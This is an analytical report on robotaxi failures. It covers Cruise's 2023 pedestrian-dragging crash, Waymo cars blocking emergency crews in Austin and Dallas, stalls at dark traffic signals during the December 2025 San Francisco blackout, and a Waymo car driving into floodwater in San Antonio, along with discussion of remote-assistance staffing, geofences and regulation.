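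Exponent describes the stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that the timing fits a gradual stop better. Either way, the stop was a lucky by-product of a check for mechanical faults. Without that check, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

### A person who vanishes

Exponent and Koopman agree about what should have happened after the impact. Exponent writes that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Even without seeing the woman, such a driver could have worked out that she was probably underneath the car, because she had been in front of it, there had been a bump, and now she was nowhere in sight.

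Software could reach the same conclusion by elimination. When the sensors lose sight of a person, a tracker can record everywhere that person might be, an area that grows no faster than people can move. The robotaxi last labelled the woman correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. Even sprinting at 6 metres per second, she would have moved less than 2 metres before the car hit something. By the time it set off again, she could have been at most about 13 metres from where the software last recognised her, and she was not in any part of that area that the sensors could see. Some of the area was hidden behind the Nissan, but the collision indicated that something was touching the robotaxi. She was therefore most likely under the car or right against it, where the sensors could not see her.

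The car had further clues, including camera images of the woman's legs and the activation of the anti-lock brakes as the wheel ran over her. The software did not combine them. Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, did so at 3:45 the next morning, before staff had received the full video. From data the car had sent to the remote assistance centre, he worked out that it had moved one or two car lengths, apparently with the woman underneath. One clue was that the picture moved up and down. It helped that Wood already knew the car had hit a person, but the car's software had tracked her for more than half a minute.

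The impact was mainly a failure to predict. The dragging began at the identify step, when the software misjudged where the woman was, and its decision to move then injured her further. To avoid dragging her, the software needed only to act on the fact that a person still exists when the sensors lose track of her, which does not require a deep understanding of people.

### When moving to safety is dangerous

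Cruise meant the pullover as a safety feature that would bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. A car stopped in a live lane blocks the road and may be hit. Cruise had also faced public criticism over stranded cars that blocked streets and obstructed fire crews. Koopman suggests this criticism may have encouraged a design that moved the car so quickly, which is plausible but unproven.

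Whether moving lowers the risk depends on who might be near the wheels. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car or against it, H the extra harm the car would then do by moving, and G the harm it avoids by clearing the lane. Moving is worthwhile only if

p × H < G

Suppose dragging someone is a thousand times as bad as blocking the lane for a few minutes. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath it is below one in a thousand. Nobody could justify an estimate that low just after the car had hit something its own software treated as a possible person. Moving the car also had unusually little benefit in this case, because it was already in the outermost lane.

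The term "minimal risk condition" hides this trade-off. Koopman points out that the engineering standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky option. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that the manoeuvre leading to the stop should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre if the car performs it without analysing its surroundings, even if the stop is stable. *Automated vehicles* (2026) generally favours moving a car that has stopped in its lane to the shoulder, but warns that a faulty car could swerve into a worse position and that a car that starts moving again after a while may confuse other drivers.

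A rule that a car must never move after stopping would cause its own problems. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) analysed public records of robotaxis that stopped when they were uncertain in *When Stopping Fails*. Some obstructed traffic or emergency crews, and others made access difficult for passengers and pedestrians.

Koopman proposes that after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be under the car. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. According to notes from the company's internal review, one of them saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps. If the car had waited ten seconds, someone might have had time to tell it to stay where it was.

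That assumes the staff would have judged the scene correctly, which is uncertain. Quinn Emanuel could not interview those operators, and Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor. Koopman also found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash, and firefighters used heavy rescue tools to lift the car off the pedestrian.

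### The recall

Cruise's handling of the crash arguably did the company more damage than the crash itself. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the company kept telling journalists that it had stopped immediately. In meetings with regulators, staff tried to play a video of the dragging over a poor internet connection but did not mention the dragging themselves. Quinn Emanuel did not find that they had intended to mislead the regulators, but Smith argues that the company intentionally misled the public at some point. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing both the car's behaviour and the omission. The chief executive resigned, the company cut about a quarter of its staff, and by January 2025 it had ceased operations.

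On November 2, 2023, Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the remedy as an update to the subsystem that detects collisions and selects the response. According to the company, the car would have remained stationary on October 2 if it had had the update. The filing does not explain what changed in the subsystem.

Cruise's software update most likely changed a rule. The old software already chose its response from the type of object, the side of the car and the severity of the impact, so Cruise could have kept the car still just by widening the conditions for an emergency stop. Cruise could also have improved detection. The day after the crash, the safety and engineering teams asked whether the fleet should stop driving until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them. Vogt and Gil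 West, the chief operating officer, decided against a pause because of the fleet's overall safety record. Nothing in the recall filing suggests that the updated software could infer that a person was under the car.

Data mainly helped Cruise estimate how often the problem might recur. After three weeks of searching past drives and running simulations, the company expected one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so the expected number of such collisions over that distance was between 0.05 and 0.5, and the software had almost no real examples to learn from. At the same rate, Waymo's fleet, with its current mileage, would have one at least every six months and perhaps every two or three weeks, so waiting to collect enough examples would mean letting people get hurt.

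A rule to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person, until a human has looked, would have prevented the dragging without more data or knowledge. Collisions with pedestrians would seldom have caused the rule to block a street, since NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists only five among 1,113 reported conflicts. Collisions with cones and debris would have caused some unnecessary stops.

The impact is harder to fix with a rule. Slowing down for every pedestrian near the road would make a robotaxi almost useless in a city centre, so the software has to judge which of them are in trouble. Most drivers would have realised that the woman was, because she was in front of a moving car and traffic was blocking her way forward. NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general, but closed it in January 2025 with a recall that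 covered only what the cars did after a collision. By then, none of them were driving themselves on public roads.

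## Emergency scenes: fire hoses, cordons and police stops

In many confusing situations, the safest response is to stay put. If the Cruise car in San Francisco had stayed where it was after the impact, it would not have dragged anyone. But emergency scenes are especially likely to confuse software, and a robotaxi that stays put there does harm if it blocks an ambulance.

Police and fire crews lay out a scene within minutes, using whatever they have brought. Fire engines block lanes, hoses run across the road, and a patrol car parked at an angle may be the only sign that a street is closed. The car's map shows none of this. Many ordinary rules also stop applying. A driver may have to cross a solid line to let a fire engine past, and a driver with a green light may be heading toward an arrest in progress. The right move depends on what the people there are doing. Someone who sees a firefighter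 pulling a hose off an engine knows roughly where the crew will be working, even without a signal.

A self-driving car has to let moving emergency vehicles past, keep out of places where crews are working, and follow instructions from police officers and firefighters. It can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others.

### Sirens, scenes and gestures

Yielding to a moving siren is the most mechanical of these tasks. Microphones can pick up a siren before the cameras can see the vehicle, and several microphones together give its direction, because the sound reaches the nearest one first. For two microphones a distance d apart, and a siren at an angle θ from straight ahead, the delay is

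d × sin θ / c

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With microphones 1.5 metres apart across the roof, a siren directly to one side produces a delay of 4.4 milliseconds, which electronics can easily measure. Sirens straight ahead and straight behind both produce no delay, so the car needs further microphones to tell them apart, and echoes off buildings blur the result. Even a perfect measurement would leave open where the ambulance wants to go and where the car should move to let it through.

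To keep out of an active emergency scene, a driver has to infer its edge from the position of the vehicles and the behaviour of the people around them. The siren may be off, the tape may not be up yet, and the edge moves as crews arrive.

To obey a gesture, the software has to find the person, determine whether they have any authority and whether the gesture is meant for this car or the one beside it, and then give the gesture priority over the traffic light. Locating someone's arms in an image is easy compared with the other steps, which require social knowledge.

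Hawkins (2024) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* that an independent evaluation found that Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals. But Lieutenant William White of the police in Austin, Texas, told a council hearing in April 2026 that self-driving cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023 and obeyed traffic signals more than they obeyed officers, according to The Austin Chronicle. Both accounts can be true, since a car may respond correctly in an evaluation and still be unreliable on a crowded street at night.

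### Early cases in San Francisco and Austin

There were few public records of these encounters from the start. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state, held a conference on how driverless cars dealt with first responders. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides for the City & County of San Francisco, says the city did not know how many times driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly there, because the operators did not disclose it. The same month, a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine collided.

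Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023) quotes the Austin fire department's reports on some of its encounters that September. On September 13, five Cruise cars got stuck among people and vehicles at an intersection closed to help a crowd leave an amphitheatre. A call to Cruise's number for first responders allowed the responders to take manual control and steer the cars out. "Not fast, but it worked," according to the report. Four days earlier, after a possibly drunk driver ran a stop sign and collided with a Cruise car, Cruise's staff could not put the car into manual mode, and a tow truck had to come.

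### A fire hose and a police stop

In October 2025 a Waymo car drove into a fire scene in Austin and backed over a hose. Once the hose filled with pressurised water, the car was stuck on it. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told the April hearing that this compromised the firefighters' tactics and safety.

It is unclear whether the car had detected the hose. An empty fire hose lies almost flat, and cars drive over many flat objects without harm. A driver who recognised the hose would expect water to come through it soon and know that a crew at the other end depended on that water. The car therefore had to detect a low strip of fabric on the road, identify it as part of a firefighting operation and predict what would happen to it.

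A Waymo car's drive through a police stop in Los Angeles the next month is less clearly a failure. At about 3:40 a.m. on November 28, 2025, officers in the city centre were making a high-risk arrest after chasing a stolen vehicle. The Waymo, with a passenger inside, came to a street that police vehicles had blocked, turned into one that was still open and drove through the scene. According to Waymo, the car was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds.

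El-Bawab, Stone and Looft (2025), in *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*, report several points in the car's favour. Waymo said other vehicles were using the same street, so the car did nothing unusual compared with other drivers that night. The police confirmed that they closed off traffic only afterwards, and said that the car had not affected their tactics.

The car had just met a police roadblock. A cautious driver would take this as a sign that the whole area might be unsafe and would hesitate before trying the next street. The car seems to have treated the roadblock only as a reason to change its route. Nobody was hurt, but the passenger had no say in going there.

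### Two cars stuck halfway through a turn

The first emergency call about a shooting at Buford's, a bar on Austin's West Sixth Street, came in at 1:58 a.m. on March 1, 2026. The shooting killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15 others. About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo car stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructed the incident, partly from a bystander's video. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and was attempting a U-turn. A police officer reached it about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on its side to contact Waymo. He got in about 30 seconds later, then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the incident lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another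 route, and officials said the delay did not affect patient care.

Minutes later, Waymo cars caused a longer blockage a few streets away. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five of the cars stood in a line at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances queuing behind them. Police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

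White's remark about traffic signals does not fully explain this, because the light changed several times while the cars stood there. Pedestrians may have been the reason. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* describes a video from the same night of a Waymo car stopped by heavy foot traffic. Refusing to drive towards pedestrians is normally a good rule. But an officer who waves a car through a crowd takes responsibility for the gap being safe, and the software would have to follow that gesture instead of the rule.

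A similar blockage happened in Dallas in late May, after a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building killed three people. Body-camera footage verified in KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) shows Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda walking up to an empty Waymo car sitting sideways in the street. The car partially blocked the route that fire trucks needed, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. Banda pressed the rider-support button and reached an employee, who said the system seemed to have a minor issue. Gadget Review's *A Self-Driving Waymo Blocked Emergency Crews at Explosion Scene For Over 3-Minutes* reports that the exchange lasted three and a half minutes before Banda could drive the car away himself.

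Waymo said the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area, as other cars were doing, and was yielding to traffic. If so, its aim was sensible, as was the Austin car's if it was turning round to get away. But a car halfway through such a turn lies across the road, where it blocks more than it would in almost any other position, and each approaching vehicle gives it another reason to wait. A driver on an open road can usually yield by pulling over and stopping, but a driver in the middle of a turn has to yield to an ambulance by finishing the turn quickly or edging towards the kerb.

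In these cases, the cars mainly failed to decide what to do, and then to recover. Unlike the Cruise car, the cars in Austin and Dallas had not been in a collision that might have left someone under the wheels, and clearing the lane would have had a very large benefit. Axios describes the Austin car as trying to balance two things at once. It also quotes Koopman's view that people can "muddle through" new and uncertain situations, while machine learning is at its worst in them.

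A recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA mentions features that stop its cars from impeding "priority vehicles". In the cases reported, these features made cars drive on when they should have waited for a school bus. A rule to clear the way can thus make a car move when it should wait, or wait when it should move, if the software misjudges whom the car is obstructing.

### The letter of July 2026

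On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems, alleging a "clear pattern" over several months of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). He wrote that cars had driven directly into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, and that some had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He added that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail.

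The letter calls this a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, the term means that nothing in the system has broken, but its design or performance is inadequate for the situation. Morrison also refused to count emergency scenes as rare "edge cases", which is the stronger position. Each scene has a different layout, but large cities have fires, crashes and arrests every day, so a company can prepare for them without knowing what the next one will look like.

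The letter names no company or incident. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) treated Waymo as the clear target and reported that companies had until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem. NHTSA asked for less in the letter, saying it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions and setting no deadline for the cars to improve.

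Waymo declined to comment to Axios, and the companies' proposals at the meetings do not appear to be public. A week after the letter, NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the problem, though it often does so for similar concerns, and it was unclear how it could penalise a company. NHTSA did say in the letter that it would use its enforcement powers against developers who left significant safety concerns unaddressed. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, presents the demand alongside a programme of deregulation and says that NHTSA has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Waymo kept expanding in the meantime. In mid-August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo was in 15 US cities and that its cars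 still kept meeting situations they had not been prepared for.

It is hard to tell how common such failures are. Austin has logged 248 incidents with self-driving cars since 2023, but that figure includes collisions and near misses of every kind, and nobody has independently verified the reports. Waymo's figures cover its preparations, not how often its cars handle an encounter well. The company reports that it had trained more than 15,000 first responders from over 75 agencies by December 2024 (Waymo, 2024).

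A high success rate would not contradict NHTSA. If a robotaxi met a siren, an emergency scene or an officer directing traffic once every 5,000 miles, Waymo's fleet would have 10,000 such encounters a quarter at 50 million miles a quarter. Handling 99% of them well would still leave 100 failures. A city's fire department could then truthfully call the failures a pattern, even if Waymo was also right to call each one unusual. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need the rate at which they block ambulances.

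### Whose understanding the remedies rely on

Microphones that detect sirens improve the car's perception, and gesture recognition is meant to give it some of the understanding it lacks. The other remedies in use mostly rely on a human to interpret the scene for the car.

A geofence is a boundary on a car's map that the car may not cross. Austin uses geofences in emergencies, according to Bray (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Update*. The city's dispatch system automatically emails the self-driving companies, and the city expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) from the scene for an hour. A car that stays outside the geofence doesn't have to recognise the scene. In effect, the company temporarily shrinks the car's operational design domain.

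On March 1 the exclusion zone was set up slowly, and emergency medical services commander Roger Patterson said it was much smaller than the city had expected. Both problems probably mattered, because the car on Nueces Street stopped about a block and a half from Buford's, well within 1,000 feet, about eight minutes after the first emergency call. A car at 25 mph crosses 1,000 feet in 27 seconds, so a prompt closure would have left ample time to cancel the pickup and send the car elsewhere. Waymo says its geofences for significant events now match or exceed what the city asks for.

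Even a perfect geofence would not keep automated cars out of every emergency scene. Cars already inside it still have to find their way out, as Waymo says the Dallas car was trying to do. Dispatchers in Austin send the email when they expect many responders, so a smaller incident may never trigger one. Nobody could have drawn a boundary around the Los Angeles arrest in advance, because nobody could know where the police chase would end.

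Hotlines and remote assistance bring in a person after the car is in trouble. The Los Angeles police have a 24-hour line for problems with Waymo. In March, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars get stuck independently of each other, but a large emergency can trap several at once. A car also would not request help if it misread a scene and detected no problem. Waymo has a more experienced US team for dealing with police and collisions, but at Sixth and Guadalupe responders still had to call to get the cars moving.

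Manual takeover relies most directly on a human, since an officer gets in and drives. It worked in Austin and Dallas, but it took up an officer's time when there was little to spare. Five council members called it "unacceptable" that emergency staff had to divert their attention in this way, in a letter to Waymo described by FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Takeover can also depend on the system that has just failed, as it did with the Cruise car that would not enter manual mode in 2023.

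Texas has built its rules largely around these human remedies. State law bars cities from regulating self-driving cars, but operators now need state approval. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new rules require emergency response plans. Bray writes that the plans must explain how to contact the company's support staff, how to remove or tow the car, and how to tell that it is driving itself. These items all concern what responders must know about the car. According to a police handout from TxDMV, the state's motor vehicle department, the department may act against an operator only if its cars are driving in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A blocked ambulance might meet that test, but that would be harder to argue in a case like Nueces Street, where officials said no patients were harmed.

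Most of the training is for emergency responders rather than the cars. Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association have created an online course that teaches police, firefighters, ambulance crews and tow-truck operators how to deal with Waymo's cars. Austin's fire department has offered to train the cars by laying out hose lines, setting up intersections and giving hand signals, so that Waymo could practise on the scenes its cars get wrong. This would be one of the cheaper ways to collect data on rare situations, because the crews who set up real emergency scenes would stage them on request. Holmes said Waymo had not accepted the offer as of the April hearing.

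## San Francisco, December 2025: robotaxis at dark traffic lights

The blockages in Austin and Dallas each involved a handful of cars, but a power cut can cause the same problem for hundreds at once. On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

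The usual rule for a dark signal is to treat it as an all-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's software includes this rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some cars stopped at dark signals and stayed there.

### How many cars stalled

Waymo has not published the number of cars that stalled. At a conference in January, it refused to give the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), any figures on the stoppages and called them trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. These cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could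 not proceed without outside help.

Some accounts misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. The stops averaged about two per car. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for each stop. But each stop lasted at least two minutes, for a total of at least 53 hours, and Waymo has not disclosed how long the cars obstructed traffic.

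*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers this an undercount because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
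| 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for remote help clearly exceed the usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew's route |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of obstructions |

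Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours, but the head of the city's emergency department said that problems with driverless cars began almost immediately. The car at the substation may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal.

Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. There had been a warning six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, when five calls to the hotline achieved nothing until the mayor sent a text message.

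### Why a car that knows the rule asks for help

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a shared pool of remote assistants, who do not monitor the cars. An available assistant answers it and moves on to the next car. This usually takes seconds, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). The car can reject the advice, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the situation itself before an assistant replies. Waymo sets staffing levels from forecasts of demand by city, time of day and mileage.

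At a dark signal, a car sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check early in its deployment as a precaution. The check makes sense for a single dark signal, because the lamps facing the car might have failed while the cross traffic still has a green light, or the car's cameras might have missed a light that is on. Avoiding a side-on collision is worth a few seconds' delay.

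During a power cut, a driver who has just passed five dark signals and a row of dark shops does not need anyone to confirm that the sixth signal is out, because neighbouring signals often share a power supply. Each car had this kind of evidence from its own route, and Waymo had it from the whole fleet, but the cars apparently made too little use of it. They needed the everyday knowledge that power cuts affect whole districts, or a message from Waymo that one was under way. More driving data would probably have helped little, since the cars could already recognise dark signals and had the rule for handling them.

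### When requests outrun the staff

Outsiders cannot calculate how overloaded the assistants were. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. An example with invented numbers can still show how a team that normally copes with ease becomes overwhelmed.

Suppose that ten assistants each need 30 seconds on average to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If requests arrive independently at an average rate of λ a minute, and P is the probability that all ten assistants are busy, the average wait in minutes is

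P / (20 − λ)

The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives P.

| Requests per minute | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.2 seconds |
| 15 | 31% | 4 seconds |
| 19 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 30 | Practically certain | Keeps growing |

In normal operation, at 10 requests a minute, the team looks overstaffed. If a blackout triples the rate to 30, ten more cars join the queue every minute than leave it, and the wait for a new request grows by 30 seconds every minute. Waymo noticed the surge at about 5 p.m. and suspended its service 55 minutes later. In the example, a surge of 55 minutes would leave 550 cars waiting, and the next car would wait over 27 minutes. Even if the rate then fell straight back to 10, the team would need another 55 minutes to clear the queue.

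That lag may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, although cars returning to the depots also had to cross dark junctions. A waiting car sends no new requests, so a real queue cannot grow forever, but most of the cars in the area are standing still by the time this limit matters.

The order in which assistants answer requests can make the delays worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary written soon after the blackout, the law scholar Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant tells the second car in a line that it may go, it still can't move until the first one does. Smith also suggests that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo has since attributed the delays to the backlog.

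At a city hearing in March 2026, supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. The distance probably mattered little. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from centres abroad and 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and a difference of a tenth of a second is trivial compared with minutes in a queue. The number of assistants is a better target for criticism. If about 70 were on duty in December, as in early 2026, there was one for every 12 cars that entered the blackout area, and they also had to serve all of Waymo's other cities.

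### One cause, hundreds of cars

A larger fleet needs fewer assistants per car if requests are independent. If requests average 10 a minute, the number in a given minute typically varies by about 3 (the square root of 10), so a capacity of 20 leaves a margin of about three times that variation. With ten times as many cars, the average is 100 and the typical variation is 10, so a capacity of 130 is enough to leave a margin of three times the variation. If each assistant handles two requests a minute, the company needs 65 assistants, rather than the 100 it would need if capacity had to grow in proportion to the fleet.

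That saving disappears when the requests have a common cause. If a blackout triples the larger fleet's request rate, 300 requests arrive each minute, but the staff can handle only 130. After an hour, a new request waits 78 minutes, compared with 30 for the smaller fleet. A company that staffs efficiently for ordinary days therefore becomes more vulnerable to a blackout as it expands, unless it keeps extra staff in reserve or its cars need help less often.

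*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the same problem on a national scale. It cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. If an emergency lockdown produced 147,000 requests at once, the last cars would wait more than half an hour, even with every operator on duty.

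Per-mile averages don't show this kind of risk. A thousand stops in one city on one evening can block ambulances when the city most needs its emergency services, while the same number spread across a whole country over a year would be a minor nuisance. San Francisco's emergency line received about 40% more calls than usual that day, mostly unrelated to driverless cars.

### What human drivers did

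The power cut also affected thousands of human drivers, but they could decide when to go without asking anyone. No available count shows how well they did. The CPUC filing mentions "erratic behavior by other drivers", and Waymo's earlier account describes gridlock so severe that police had to direct traffic. City officials advised residents to stay at home.

Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its ride-hailing cars had completed all their rides that day without interruption. Those cars had a human driver supervising driver-assistance software, and Tesla competes with Waymo, so the claim mainly suggests that cars with human drivers could still get through. Some human drivers did get stuck behind a robotaxi. Joseph Augusto, a ride-hailing driver, testified that he had been trapped in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo with nobody in it to talk to.

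### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars have the reason for the dark signals and send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say at the March hearing how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

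Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's delay in suspending service supports his view. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said at the hearing that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations and that PG&E's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic. But the software also contributed, because it made cars wait for an answer in places where they blocked traffic.

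Regulators have done little about the cause. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the agency's staff asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved Waymo's expansion to more of California in August. San Diego's public transport agency had protested, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that its objections fell outside their review. A state law does address the hotline, requiring operators since July 1, 2026 to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

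Three days after that requirement took effect, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock following the Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). In November, flooded streets stopped several more in the city, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Telling cars about a power cut does not help in either situation. A fleet also needs measures such as spare staff, early suspension of service or cars that can clear the road without help, for times when something its engineers have not thought of stops many cars at once.

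### Whether stopping was the safer error

For one car at one junction, a short stop was the safer error, because driving into cross traffic can kill someone. Neither Waymo's filing nor the city's describes a collision at a dark signal involving a Waymo car. But the harm from waiting grows with every minute and every additional car, while the risk of crossing stays roughly the same, so stopping is no longer the cautious choice after 40 minutes in front of an ambulance.

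Robotaxis could limit how long they wait for remote help. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, says that if a truck's request for help goes unanswered, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are also designed to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance, but Waymo says that on December 20 the answers were only late. Smith says that a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as one that still depends on a human to take over.

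In gridlock, a car may be unable to pull over, and its best remaining option might be to treat the junction as an all-way stop and cross without confirmation. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars could often have done this safely. But Waymo has not said how many of those crossings an assistant approved first, and the cars may have requested help at the junctions where crossing was most dangerous.

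## Flooded roads, 2026: driving into water and stopping in front of it

Waymo's cars waited at San Francisco's dark signals when they could often have gone, but on the night of April 20, 2026, one in San Antonio, Texas, made the opposite error. It was driving empty through heavy rain on a road with a 40 mph limit when it came to a flooded stretch, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). No one was injured. GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that Waymo spent most of that Friday getting the car out of the creek.

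### The car had detected the water

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The detect step had therefore worked, and so had most of the identify step, since the software had classed the water as something the car might not get through. The response failed at the decide step, when the software kept the car going anyway.

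Waymo defines the defect as slowing without stopping after detecting such water, and limits it to higher-speed roads. Detecting the water too late to stop would be a different defect, though it could in principle have produced the same result. From 40 mph, a car needs about 53 metres to stop with gentle braking (3 m/s²) and 23 metres with hard braking (7 m/s²), and the filing doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the flood.

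The filing does not explain why the software did not stop the car. It may have treated the flood as a large puddle. Slowing down is the right response to shallow water, because at speed a thin layer can lift the tyres off the road, but it is not enough in deep water, which lifts a car at any speed. The restriction to faster roads suggests another possibility. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, so the planner may have given more weight to keeping the car moving there than on a quiet street.

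Waymo also had earlier warnings. About two weeks before, high water had caught another of its cars at a San Antonio junction. In Phoenix, floodwater had trapped Waymo cars with passengers inside, including during a storm the previous September, after which the company paused service for three days. The filing's chronology begins on April 20 and includes none of these incidents.

### Why depth is hard to measure

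A driver can see that a road is flooded without knowing whether the water is 10 centimetres or a metre deep. A car's sensors have the same difficulty, for reasons that vary by sensor.

The beam from a roof lidar about 2 metres up hits water 30 metres ahead at less than 4 degrees to the surface. At that angle, smooth water reflects about two thirds of the light onwards, away from the car, and muddy water absorbs or scatters most of the rest. The lidar therefore often gets no reading where the road should be. Sometimes it gets a false one, when a pulse bounces off the water, hits a wall and comes back the same way. The software then places part of the wall below the road, where its mirror image would be. Ripples and raindrops send back some light, which helps to locate the surface but not the bottom.

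Radar is no better at measuring the water's depth, because car radar waves penetrate less than a millimetre into water. Cameras show how far the water extends, but brown water looks much the same at any depth, and at night it may look like wet asphalt.

The map offers an indirect way to measure depth. Still water is level, so its depth at any point is

height of the road at the water's edge − height of the road at that point

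If a map shows that the road at the water's edge is 55 centimetres higher than at the bottom of an underpass, the water at the bottom is about 55 centimetres deep. This method needs a map with accurate heights, and it becomes unreliable if the water is flowing or has washed away part of the road. It is not clear whether Waymo's software uses it.

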